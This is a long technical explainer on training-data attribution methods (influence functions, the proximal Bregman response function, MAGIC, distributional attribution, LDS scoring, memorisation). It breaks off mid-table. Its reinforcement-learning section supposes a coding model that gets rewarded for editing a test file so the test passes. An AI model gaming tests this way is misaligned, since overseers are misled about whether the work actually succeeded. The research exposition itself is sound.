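Convexity matters less than the original theory suggested. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if H is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, then a slightly reweighted loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. But retraining from scratch may lead to a different point.

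### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae and colleagues turned leave-one-out retraining into the influence formula through five successive changes and measured the effect of each. The table shows these changes for the one-weight model, stopped early at θ = 1, with damping of 0.25 and the 10 removed. We run every other optimisation to completion.

| Procedure | Resulting θ | Difference from the row above | Name of the difference |
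|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from the original starting weight | 2 | | |
| Start from the stopped weight instead | 2 | 0 | Warm-start gap |
| Also penalise moving away from the stopped weight | 1.75 | 0.25 | Proximity gap |
| Penalise changes in predictions instead of errors | −1.25 | 3 | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the curved response with a straight line | −0.8 | 0.45 | Linearization error |
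| Calculate the inverse curvature approximately | −0.8 | 0 | Solver error |

The warm-start gap is zero because this loss has only one minimum, and the solver error is zero because inverting a single number is easy. In a large network, either may be nonzero.

The non-convergence gap is large enough here to reverse the sign of the change in θ. Retraining without the 10 raises θ from 1 to 2, even though the 10 was pulling θ upwards. θ rises because of the extra training, which would have taken it to 4 with the 10 included. The influence formula predicts a fall of 1.8, which better describes what the 10 contributes.

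Bae and colleagues use "gap" for a difference in estimand between two procedures, which means that even exact calculations would give different results. They use "error" when the estimand stays the same but the estimator becomes less accurate.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The fourth row of the table gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the target that Bae and colleagues propose for influence functions. If θₛ stands for the stopped weights and f(θ, x) for the network's output on input x, the PBRF for removing example k is the response of the weights that minimise

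(1/n) × Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) × Lₖ(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at a new output y exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old output yₛ. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the output,

D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ℓ′(yₛ) × (y − yₛ)

For half the squared error, this is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions, whatever the correct answer is. For the usual classification loss, minimising the first term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions.

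The second term pushes the weights towards a higher loss on example k, which represents removing that example's influence on the weights. The third term keeps the weights near where they were, and its λ is the damping constant from the influence formula.

Without the second term, the stopped network would already minimize the objective, because the other two terms are zero there and are never negative. The parameters move only if an example loses weight, so the PBRF excludes the effect of extra training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes through the proof that the damped Gauss-Newton influence formula is exactly the rate of change of the PBRF at ε = 0.

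The PBRF treats the stopped model as if the examples' pulls balanced, then removes one pull. The result is not a model that anyone would get by leaving out the example and training normally. In the one-weight model, the PBRF gives −1.25, below every training target. The result also depends on when training stopped. At θ = 1, the target of 10 is further away than it would be at the mean, so it pulls harder.

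### Twenty deletions per model

Bae and colleagues trained each network on all its data, then deleted one random training example and recalculated every step of the decomposition. They did this for 20 examples per network. To reduce the effect of chance, cold-start retraining used the same starting weights as the original run and initially the same order of batches. It ran 1.5 times as long as the original run, while the procedures that started from the trained weights ran half as long as the original.

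Each difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scales vary between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small multilayer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
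| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The influence formula and retraining agree for the logistic regression, which satisfies all three assumptions. In the neural networks, nearly all the disagreement comes from the gaps. The transformer, a small language model, is the clearest case of early stopping. Bae and colleagues ended its training after 10 epochs (passes through the data) because it had begun to overfit. Its largest difference was the non-convergence gap. Its linearization and solver errors were also far from negligible, which is a reason for caution about larger language models.

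They then compared the change in test loss that influence functions predicted with the change under each possible target. The table shows correlations for three networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with rank correlations in brackets.

| Target | Small multilayer network | LeNet | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | −0.55 (0.01) | −0.19 (0.12) | 0.09 (−0.06) |
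| Warm-start retraining | 0.22 (0.35) | 0.32 (0.25) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| PBRF | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.81 (0.76) |

Influence scores had no clear relationship to cold-start retraining. The rank correlation is about zero, so a few unusual deletions probably produced the value of −0.55, and the paper's appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. The −0.55 therefore isn't evidence that influence functions get the sign wrong.

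The agreement with the PBRF is strong but uneven. LeNet's rank correlation was 0.52, so the predicted order was often wrong, even though the predictions for the few largest effects were probably good. This matters to anyone who uses influence functions to choose which examples to inspect.

The warm-start correlations are much lower than the 0.86 that Koh and Liang found for their image network. One likely reason is that Koh and Liang tested the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence, while Bae and colleagues chose examples at random. Most randomly chosen examples have effects so small that the effect of extra training can easily hide them.

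In Bae and colleagues' experiments on the small network, longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large weights shrank all the differences. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so raising λ to stabilize the calculation also moves the target further from retraining. Removing a tenth or more of the data at once sharply increased the linearization error.

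### Is the argument circular?

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence functions often predicted retraining badly in neural networks, and called them "fragile". Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates are accurate for a different question. A sceptic could object that any estimator is accurate if we are free to choose its target afterwards. The PBRF's damping term, for instance, was added to the formula to make a matrix invertible, not because anyone had asked for a counterfactual in which the weights stay close to their old values. ICH's guideline for trials warns against choosing the estimator before the target.

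The objection is right about the choice of target but not about the experiment. The influence formula matches the PBRF's slope at ε = 0 by construction, but the experiment compares it with the full response at ε = 1/n, which requires a separate optimisation. The agreement could have been poor, and for LeNet's rankings it was only moderate. The high correlations show that linearization and the approximate solver introduce little error in small networks, but they are not evidence that the PBRF is worth knowing.

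Better evidence for its relevance comes from an experiment in the paper's appendix that uses the ordinary training loss. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference. Wei and colleagues later recommended this correction for measuring sensitivity. The table gives the correlation between this difference and influence estimates for small multilayer networks. These estimates used the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

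| Data | Warm start alone | Difference between two continued runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Building energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of extra training greatly improves the agreement, even when the training objective has no penalty on changing the predictions or the weights. So influence functions carry information about how a small trained network responds to the removal of a training example under its real loss, though this information is less precise than the PBRF correlations suggest.

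The PBRF's relevance to a user who wants to delete data depends on what the user will do next. Someone who plans to remove a document and retrain from scratch needs the cold-start effect, which the influence scores in these experiments did not predict. Anyone who claims that a model would not have learned some behaviour without a particular document also needs the cold-start effect. The PBRF is much closer to what someone needs if they will keep the existing model and want to weaken one example's effect on it without changing the rest of its behaviour.

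Bae and colleagues point out that many users only want to find mislabelled or unusually influential examples, and don't need the exact retraining effect for that. This is a fair defence, but these users can check the labels directly, and should judge the method by how many bad examples it finds.

### How long the prediction lasts

Schioppa and colleagues reached a related but narrower conclusion by following the training run step by step. They examined five assumptions behind influence methods and found ways around four: convexity, the invertibility of H, ignoring the training path, and TracIn's practice of adding up the effects of separate steps. Adding them up is wrong because a change at one step alters the gradients at every later step, and Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term.

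Influence function estimates still rely on the assumption that a small change to the loss leads to a proportionally small change in the final weights. But two runs with slightly different losses can move apart exponentially. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has a minimum on each side of zero and curves downwards near w = 0. There, each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance between two nearby runs by about 1.4, so the distance grows about tenfold in seven steps.

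Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper limit on the divergence that grows exponentially with the sum of the step sizes. They also measured the divergence, because an upper limit alone doesn't show that real runs diverge that fast. They continued training BERT, a language model, to classify sentiment and a ResNet to classify photographs, with and without extra weight on 16 examples. Even with the same batches and random choices in both runs, the models' weights diverged exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

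To test how well influence scores predict the results, they then slightly reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, continued training, and compared the loss on 16 test examples with the loss after the same training on the unmodified data. For BERT, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions predict only the effect of a limited number of further training steps, and that it is a mistake to evaluate them against retraining from scratch.

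This seems to conflict with the correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 that Bae and colleagues found for the difference between two continued runs. The likely explanation is that their small networks had trained for 1,000 epochs and were close to a minimum, where the loss mostly curves upwards and nearby runs stay close to each other.

The two papers' targets also differ. Schioppa and colleagues limit the number of steps on the real loss, while the PBRF allows any number of steps but penalises movement away from the trained model. Bae and colleagues note that stopping early and penalising movement have similar effects when the loss is quadratic, so the targets may often agree. Someone interested in a particular number of fine-tuning steps can measure the effect directly on a few examples.

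Schioppa and colleagues suggest using influence functions for such short interventions. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the right answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples that shared the wrong label. For the ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2 percent on average.

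### Large language models

The main obstacle to calculating influences in a large language model is the size of the curvature matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its curvature matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The EK-FAC approximation replaces this matrix with two matrices of about 17 million entries each, plus a correction to the scale of each direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to calculate influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million parameters.

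In one example from Grosse and colleagues, the training texts with the most influence on a response about an AI being shut down were about human survival and shared few words with the response. This finding concerns which texts the response is sensitive to. They checked their estimates against slower iterative methods of calculating the same formula, which tests for solver error. Agreement between the methods cannot show that the model would have responded differently if those texts had been absent from its training.

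In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that influence functions mostly do not. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one experiment, the training data mixed harmful instructions with benign ones. After the fine-tuned model complied with a harmful request, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence on the response was harmful.

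With equal numbers of harmful and benign examples in Llama's data, the LiSSA version of influence functions succeeded for 95 percent of requests. With 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones, it succeeded for 0.3 percent, compared with 8 percent for picking at random. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded for 97.7 percent. This method's advantage over LiSSA was smaller further down the ranking. On Mistral, it placed only 16 percent of the harmful examples near the top, compared with 11 percent for LiSSA.

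A benign example's high influence score could in principle be correct. For a request about insider trading, one method gave its top score to a list of ways to recycle paper, and training on that list might have made any numbered list more likely. But the harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, since Llama complied with 0.5 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign data alone and with 90.5 percent after fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful data. The influence scores would have badly misled an auditor looking for the cause of that change.

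One of the three explanations Li and colleagues propose is that damping overwhelms the curvature. If λ is much larger than the curvature in most directions, the inverse matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the formula reduces to comparing gradients. This fits their finding that LiSSA and a method with no curvature at all gave nearly identical results. They describe the effect of damping as approximation error, but heavy damping also changes the PBRF, because λ is part of its definition, so a more accurate solver would converge on the same unhelpful ranking.

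Their second explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the influence methods was unstable across checkpoints.

The third argument is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which need not match changes in behaviour. The evidence offered is that fine-tuning Llama on harmful data and on benign data moved its weights the same distance, 0.13, but had completely different effects on safety. This argument is weaker because an influence score also depends on the direction in which the weights move, since the formula multiplies the movement by the gradient of the test loss.

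They did not calculate the PBRF for these models, so their results cannot show whether their estimates of the PBRF were inaccurate or the PBRF itself is useless for finding harmful data. Better computation could fix only the first problem.

### The PBRF as a standard

Later researchers have mostly accepted the PBRF as the target and tried to estimate it more accurately. Barez and colleagues describe ASTRA, a 2025 method that uses EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver. ASTRA reduces solver error but leaves the three gaps unchanged.

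*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) addresses linearization error for groups of examples. The standard method adds up the members' separate influences, so a total near zero may mean that no member matters or that large effects cancel. It also ignores that removing examples removes their curvature. In the one-weight model, the formula divides by 1.25, the curvature plus the damping. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the correct divisor is 1. Using it changes the estimate from −1.8 to −2.25, the exact PBRF change.

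Choi and colleagues split each group into clusters and use a correction of this kind to reweight the clusters' contributions. On logistic regression and two neural networks, this predicted the PBRF better than simple addition did. They state that their reference is the PBRF rather than retraining, so the improvement does not show that the method better predicts the effect of deleting groups of data and retraining.

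*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes an application that suits the PBRF well. The method steers a language model by shifting its internal activations towards those of texts that express a concept, giving more weight to texts with a high influence on the concept. Because the PBRF penalises changes to other predictions, it favours texts that are specific to the concept over texts that would disturb the model broadly. The method reduced toxicity and increased truthfulness more than existing methods of the same type. It involves no retraining, so it doesn't matter here that the PBRF differs from the result of retraining.

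Other researchers have kept closer to the original question about training. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call the use of influence functions in deep, non-convex networks an open challenge. They point to SOURCE, a 2024 method that combines the influence formula with unrolled differentiation so that its estimates reflect the path of training. It is more accurate when the data leave many optima possible or when training has several stages, as it does in most language models. But Barez and colleagues warn that approximation errors compound along the path, and that the path itself varies from run to run with chance factors such as data order.

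## Is the question about one trained model or every model the data could produce?

Training on the same data with a different random seed produces a different model. "The effect of a training example" can therefore mean its effect on one particular run, its average effect across runs, or its effect on the whole distribution of runs.

Suppose we train a model with four seeds and record each run's score on a test question. We then repeat the four runs without example A, again without only example B, and again without only example C. The numbers are invented.

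| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Without A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Without B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Without C | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 |

Removing A raises every score by 1. Removing B leaves the mean unchanged but makes the result of training much harder to predict. Removing C produces the same four scores from different seeds, so the distribution of scores doesn't change. But C lowered the score of the model from seed 1 from 6 to 4, which matters if that is the model a company released.

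### Following one run

Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any such prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − mean output)² + variance of the output over seeds

No method can reduce the second part, because it does not come from the choice of data. In the invented example, a perfect prediction of the mean without B would still have an average squared error of 8. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose a different target, which they call single-model attribution. They fix the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that the same data always give the same model and the variance is zero.

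Even with the seed fixed, the counterfactual depends on how the example is removed. If every later example moves up one place, all the later batches change too. Researchers usually delete the example from its batch and leave the other batches unchanged.

Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect on a single run. Let rₜ be the rate at which the weights after t steps change as we reduce the weight of example k. Each training step updates it as follows:

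rₜ₊₁ = (I − η × Hₜ) × rₜ + η × sₜ

Here η is the step size, I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the curvature of the batch's average loss, and sₜ is example k's share of the batch gradient, which is zero if k is not in the batch. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which later training partly undoes when the loss curves upwards. The second term adds the effect of reducing the example's contribution to the current step.

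In the two-weight model from the section on missing examples, the curvature for b is ½ and the step size is 1. The value of b goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, so

r₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 − 1) = −0.5

r₂ = ½ × (−0.5) + ½ × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

This is the −0.5 that we found earlier by differentiating the whole run at once.

A computer can update r alongside the weights during training, but it needs a separate r for every example or group of interest. MAGIC instead starts with how the chosen output depends on the model's final weights, then works backwards through the run, one step at a time, to find how the output depends on each example's weight. One backward pass gives the exact derivative for every training example, but only for one output, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The REPLAY algorithm keeps memory use low by recomputing most of the intermediate states.

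Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of examples, retraining with the same randomness, and comparing the model's actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1 percent of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. It was less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, because a straight line describes large changes less well than small ones.

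MAGIC requires smooth training, in which a small change to the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. This is why its results are compatible with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that two runs with slightly different losses can diverge exponentially. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom accept that no method that adds up separate effects can predict those well. They look for a smooth variant of the procedure, or train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which leaves the data from those steps out of the analysis. So MAGIC works very well for developers who plan for it, but an investigator may find that an existing model came from a run whose response to missing data is close to unpredictable.

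Some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 also exists because the earlier methods in the comparison, TRAK and EK-FAC, were not designed to predict what happens under one particular seed.

### When the model saw the example

Large language models often see each training text only once, and a text's influence can depend on when the model sees it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, study the effect of removing an example from one step of one training run. They call this trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence and credit the idea to Hara and colleagues (2019). They estimate it with the recursion above, setting sₜ to zero at all steps but that one.

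Suppose we halve the size of the second step in the two-weight model, so that b goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.625. Removing the second example only from the first step gives a final b of 0.25, a change of −0.375. Removing it only from the second step gives 0.5, a change of −0.125. Removing it from both gives 0, a change of −0.625, which is larger than the two separate changes combined.

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it gives identical copies of a text the same score wherever they appeared in training. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits for three epochs. They removed examples from either the last epoch or all three, keeping the batch order the same. Their own estimates correlated strongly with the true effects of both removals. The influence function gave the same scores for both, and these correlated only weakly with the true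 effects.

They then estimated the influence of each batch on the final validation loss of Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1 percent of the Pile, a large text collection. Influence was very high briefly at the start, fell to a low level, and rose gradually towards the end. Texts from the middle of training lose influence because the model learns the same things from similar texts that come later.

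However, Wang and colleagues divided each score by the step size at the time, so the scores give the effect per unit of step size. The effect of skipping a batch also depends on how large the step was. Training schedules usually start and end with small steps, so the actual effects at both ends may be less striking. An experiment on data selection gives more direct evidence. Choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 improved the model almost as much as doing so throughout training.

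The best moment to remove an example can also depend on the behaviour of interest. In a toy model in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), the influence of "dog" on learning "cat" peaked around step 6,000. Retraining without "dog" for limited periods showed that "dog" mattered most at a different stage for learning "sparrow". All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the later training data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* contrasts this with cases where the learner affects its own future data.

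### Effects on the spread of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data. Let X be the output of a model trained on everything with a random seed, and Y the output of a model trained without example k. The distributional influence of k is a chosen measure of the difference between the distributions of X and Y. They give three versions:

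| Version | Definition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] − E[Y] | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | Var(Y) − Var(X) | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | W₂(X, Y) | 1 | 2.12 | 0 |

The last three columns apply the definitions to the invented example. The Wasserstein distance W₂ between two equally long lists of scores is the square root of the average squared difference between scores after both lists are sorted and paired in order. For B the differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, which gives √4.5, or about 2.12. This version detects changes in both mean and spread but not their direction, so it doesn't show whether an example is helpful or harmful. C scores zero on every version because comparing distributions ignores which seed produced which score.

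Mlodozeniec and colleagues show the difference in a regression with one input variable. Removing the data point x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other point. Removing x₃₁ changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. This gave x₃₁ the largest Wasserstein influence, which an analyst who used only the mean would have missed.

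This happens on real data too. The researchers trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete and to recognise digits, then retrained them without random groups of examples and ranked the groups by influence. The top tenth by mean influence shared 47 and 54 percent of its members, respectively, with the top tenth by Wasserstein influence, but only 8 and 11 percent with the top tenth by variance. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10 percent. So a method that is good at finding data that change average behaviour may be useless for finding data that make behaviour inconsistent. In their tests, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

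They also prove a theorem that gives influence functions a new justification. If a run converges to a local minimum, the r from the recursion converges to

H⁺ × ∇Lₖ + a component along directions in which the loss is flat

where H is the curvature at that minimum, ∇Lₖ is the gradient of the example's loss, and H⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts H only in the directions where the loss curves. The first term is the influence function. The theorem needs six assumptions:

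1. The curvature of the loss and the example's gradient are bounded and do not change abruptly.
2. The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
3. The weights and r stay bounded throughout training.
4. The example's gradient has no component along flat directions at a minimum.
5. Every nonzero curvature at a minimum exceeds some fixed positive amount.
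6. Near the minima, training with infinitesimally small steps converges fast enough, and uniformly over starting points.

None of these requires a convex loss or a single minimum, which improves on the classical derivation. To sample from the models that training without an example would produce, one can train several models on all the data and shift each by its own influence estimate. In the concrete experiment, the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training and matched more closely with smaller steps.

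But the theorem still applies only if training converges, so the PBRF better describes a network stopped early. The theorem also concerns a small reweighting, not full removal. Two quantities can also approach the same limit while their ratio stays far from one. In the two-weight model with fixed-size steps, for example, the derivative and the influence formula both approach zero, but after ten steps the derivative is ten times as large.

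Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpret the poor match between influence scores and retraining, calling leave-one-out "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of models so slightly that a single retraining mostly measures the effect of chance. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged hundreds of seeds for each removed example. This is good evidence that the average effect exists and is predictable in a small network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what happened in one run.

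### Scoring a method against retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and retrains on each subset with several seeds. For each subset, the researcher adds up the method's scores for the examples in the subset to predict the model's output on a query. The researcher then computes the rank correlation, across subsets, between these predictions and the retrained models' average output over seeds. The LDS is the average of this correlation over queries.

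The LDS therefore targets the mean output over seeds after removing large random groups of training examples. A high score does not show that a method can predict one run, the effect of one example, or a change in variance. Scores with different targets can also share the name. Ilyas and Engstrom call their 0.96 an LDS, but they fixed the randomness and removed only 1 percent of the data, so it is not comparable with ordinary LDS scores.

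Even the ordinary score usually misses its own target, because researchers can afford only a few seeds per subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, derive the size of the error for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated a typical λ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The formula then gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect:

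| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With five seeds, a common choice, a method could look much worse on images than on text just because image training is noisier. Noise lowers every method's expected score on a task by the same factor, so it matters less for choosing between methods on that task.

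Vary and colleagues correct the score by training at least two models on each subset, estimating the noise from the differences between them, and subtracting its contribution. This let them reproduce the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias from using few subsets. With M subsets, the expected rank correlation differs from the true value ρ by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where τ is Kendall's measure of agreement. For example, if ρ were 0.5 and τ were 0.35, ten subsets would give a score about 0.04 too low on average. With this correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on CIFAR-10 as 96 without it. Converting the corrected score to a rank correlation assumes that predictions and outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution, which held well in their tests.

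### A check with 2,550 training runs

Few researchers have directly measured the average effect of single examples on a language model, because it takes so many training runs. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did so in *LoRIF* to test a compressed version of influence functions they had built for models of up to 70 billion parameters. They took 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on the full set and once without each chosen sequence, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.

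Runs with the same seed used the same starting weights and batches, apart from the missing sequence. Pairing runs this way removes much of the noise from each difference, and the target is still the average effect over seeds. For each of 487 queries, the researchers ranked the 50 sequences by measured effect and by predicted effect. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on.

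These correlations are modest but clearly above zero, unlike the near-zero rank correlations with cold-start retraining in Bae and colleagues' digit networks. This supports the view that noise hid part of the agreement in earlier tests. Because the researchers picked the sequences before calculating any scores, the agreement is not limited to unusually influential ones. The confidence intervals (about ±0.012) cover variation between queries but not the choice of the 50 sequences or the seeds. The corpus has only 1,024 sequences, so each one matters far more than a document would in ordinary pretraining.

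A second experiment, on the full corpus of 232,585 text blocks, changed the length of training as well as the data. Removing the 25 percent of blocks that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 13.1 on the chosen queries. Because the number of epochs stayed the same, the models trained on less data also took fewer steps, so the 13.1 increase combines the effect of removing those blocks with the effect of shorter training. The comparison with LoGRA, whose choice of blocks raised perplexity by 12.7, avoids this problem because both sets of models took the same number of steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead kept the number of steps constant when they removed data, which is a different counterfactual.

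### Memorisation without retraining

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, follow the order that ICH recommends for trials. They state the estimand, then the assumptions that connect it to observable data, and only then the estimator. The estimand is the average effect of training on a batch of texts at step g on the model's ability to predict those same texts at a later checkpoint c:

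E[Y_c(g) − Y_c(∞)], averaged over texts trained on at step g

Y_c(g) is the log-probability that the model gives a text at checkpoint c after training on it at step g. Y_c(∞) is the log-probability the model would have given the text at checkpoint c if it had never trained on that text. Nobody can observe this second value.

To estimate the missing quantity, they use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Suppose a batch has an average log-probability of −105 just before the model trains on it and −85 at a later checkpoint, a rise of 20. Over the same period, texts held out of training rise from −100 to −90. The model would presumably have improved by about 10 on the batch without training on it, so the estimated memorisation is 20 − 10 = 10. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 5, because the batch was harder to predict from the start.

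The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved equally on the batch and the held-out texts (parallel trends), and that training on a text has no effect before it happens. We can't confirm the first assumption from data, but it is plausible when developers shuffle the training data and draw the held-out texts from the same source.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first epoch, the models had forgotten many of the earlier batches and remembered the last ones best. The researchers suggest that developers place texts early in training if they want to use them without the model memorising them.

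This target is defined for one training run and a group of texts, not a single text. Lesci and colleagues contrast it with earlier studies that averaged over many runs, which they say measured the memorisation of an architecture instead of a model. Relying on single runs is a limitation for their advice about data order, because that advice concerns future runs. The Pythia models all saw the data in the same order, so similar patterns across model sizes are weaker evidence than similar patterns across several shuffles would be.

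They also examine a popular shortcut, which counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it word for word. This assumes the model could not have done so without training on the text. The assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one.

### Which target fits which use

The right target depends mainly on whether the model in question already exists.

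| Use | Target | What an analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a released model behaves badly | Effect on that run | The seed, data order and training code, and a smooth enough run |
| Checking whether a released model memorised a collection of texts | Average effect of those texts on that run | Checkpoints and comparable held-out texts |
| Deciding which data to filter out of future models | Mean and spread over seeds | Retraining with many seeds, or a method tested against it |
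| Deciding when in training to use sensitive texts | Effect of each position, averaged over runs | Runs with several data orders |

Basing a filtering policy on the mean alone can be dangerous. If a score below 2 in the invented example meant that a model was unsafe, removing B would leave the average at 5 but make one run in four unsafe. For a developer who trains only one large model, the chance that it turns out unsafe matters more than the average across runs. Estimating that chance takes more runs than estimating a mean, which is currently realistic only for small models.

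Evidence about averages can point to the wrong cause of a released model's behavior. An auditor who retrained ten smaller models with and without a set of documents might find that the documents make harmful answers more common on average. That would be a good reason to filter them out next time, but it would not show that the released model would have behaved better without them, because the documents could have had no effect, or the opposite effect, with the seed the developer used.

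## What if the model's behaviour changes its later training data?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader or a simulated environment gives each rollout in a batch a reward. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. Suppose a coding model happens to pass a test early in training by editing the test file. The reward makes it slightly more likely to do this again, so later batches contain more edited test files, and the model learns from those too. Without the early rollout, some of the later ones would not exist.

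In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Amit Rege distinguishes two counterfactuals for a learner whose behaviour changes its later training data. Both cancel the update the learner made after one event. Replay then trains the altered learner on the same later data that the original learner saw. Conditional intervention keeps the history up to and including the event, then lets the altered learner collect new data. Those data depend on chance, so the effect under conditional intervention is an average over the possible futures that follow one real history. With a fixed dataset, the learner doesn't affect its later data, and the average replay effect equals the intervention effect.

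### A bandit with two arms

A bandit is a slot machine with several arms, and the learner has to find out which one pays best. In this example the left arm always pays and the right arm pays 95 percent of the time. The learner pulls left with probability p, which starts at 0.25. After a rewarded pull on the left arm, it updates the log-odds of pulling left, log[p/(1 − p)]:

new log-odds = old log-odds + step size ÷ probability of the arm it pulled

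After a rewarded pull on the right arm it subtracts the same kind of term, and after an unrewarded pull it changes nothing.

In round 1 the learner pulls left and gets a reward. With a step size of 0.275, its log-odds rise from −1.1 to 0, so p rises to 0.5. In round 2 the step size is 2. What would the final p have been if the learner had not learned from round 1 and so entered round 2 with p still at 0.25?

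| Round 2 | Chance, original learner | Chance, altered learner | Final p, original learner | Final p, altered learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
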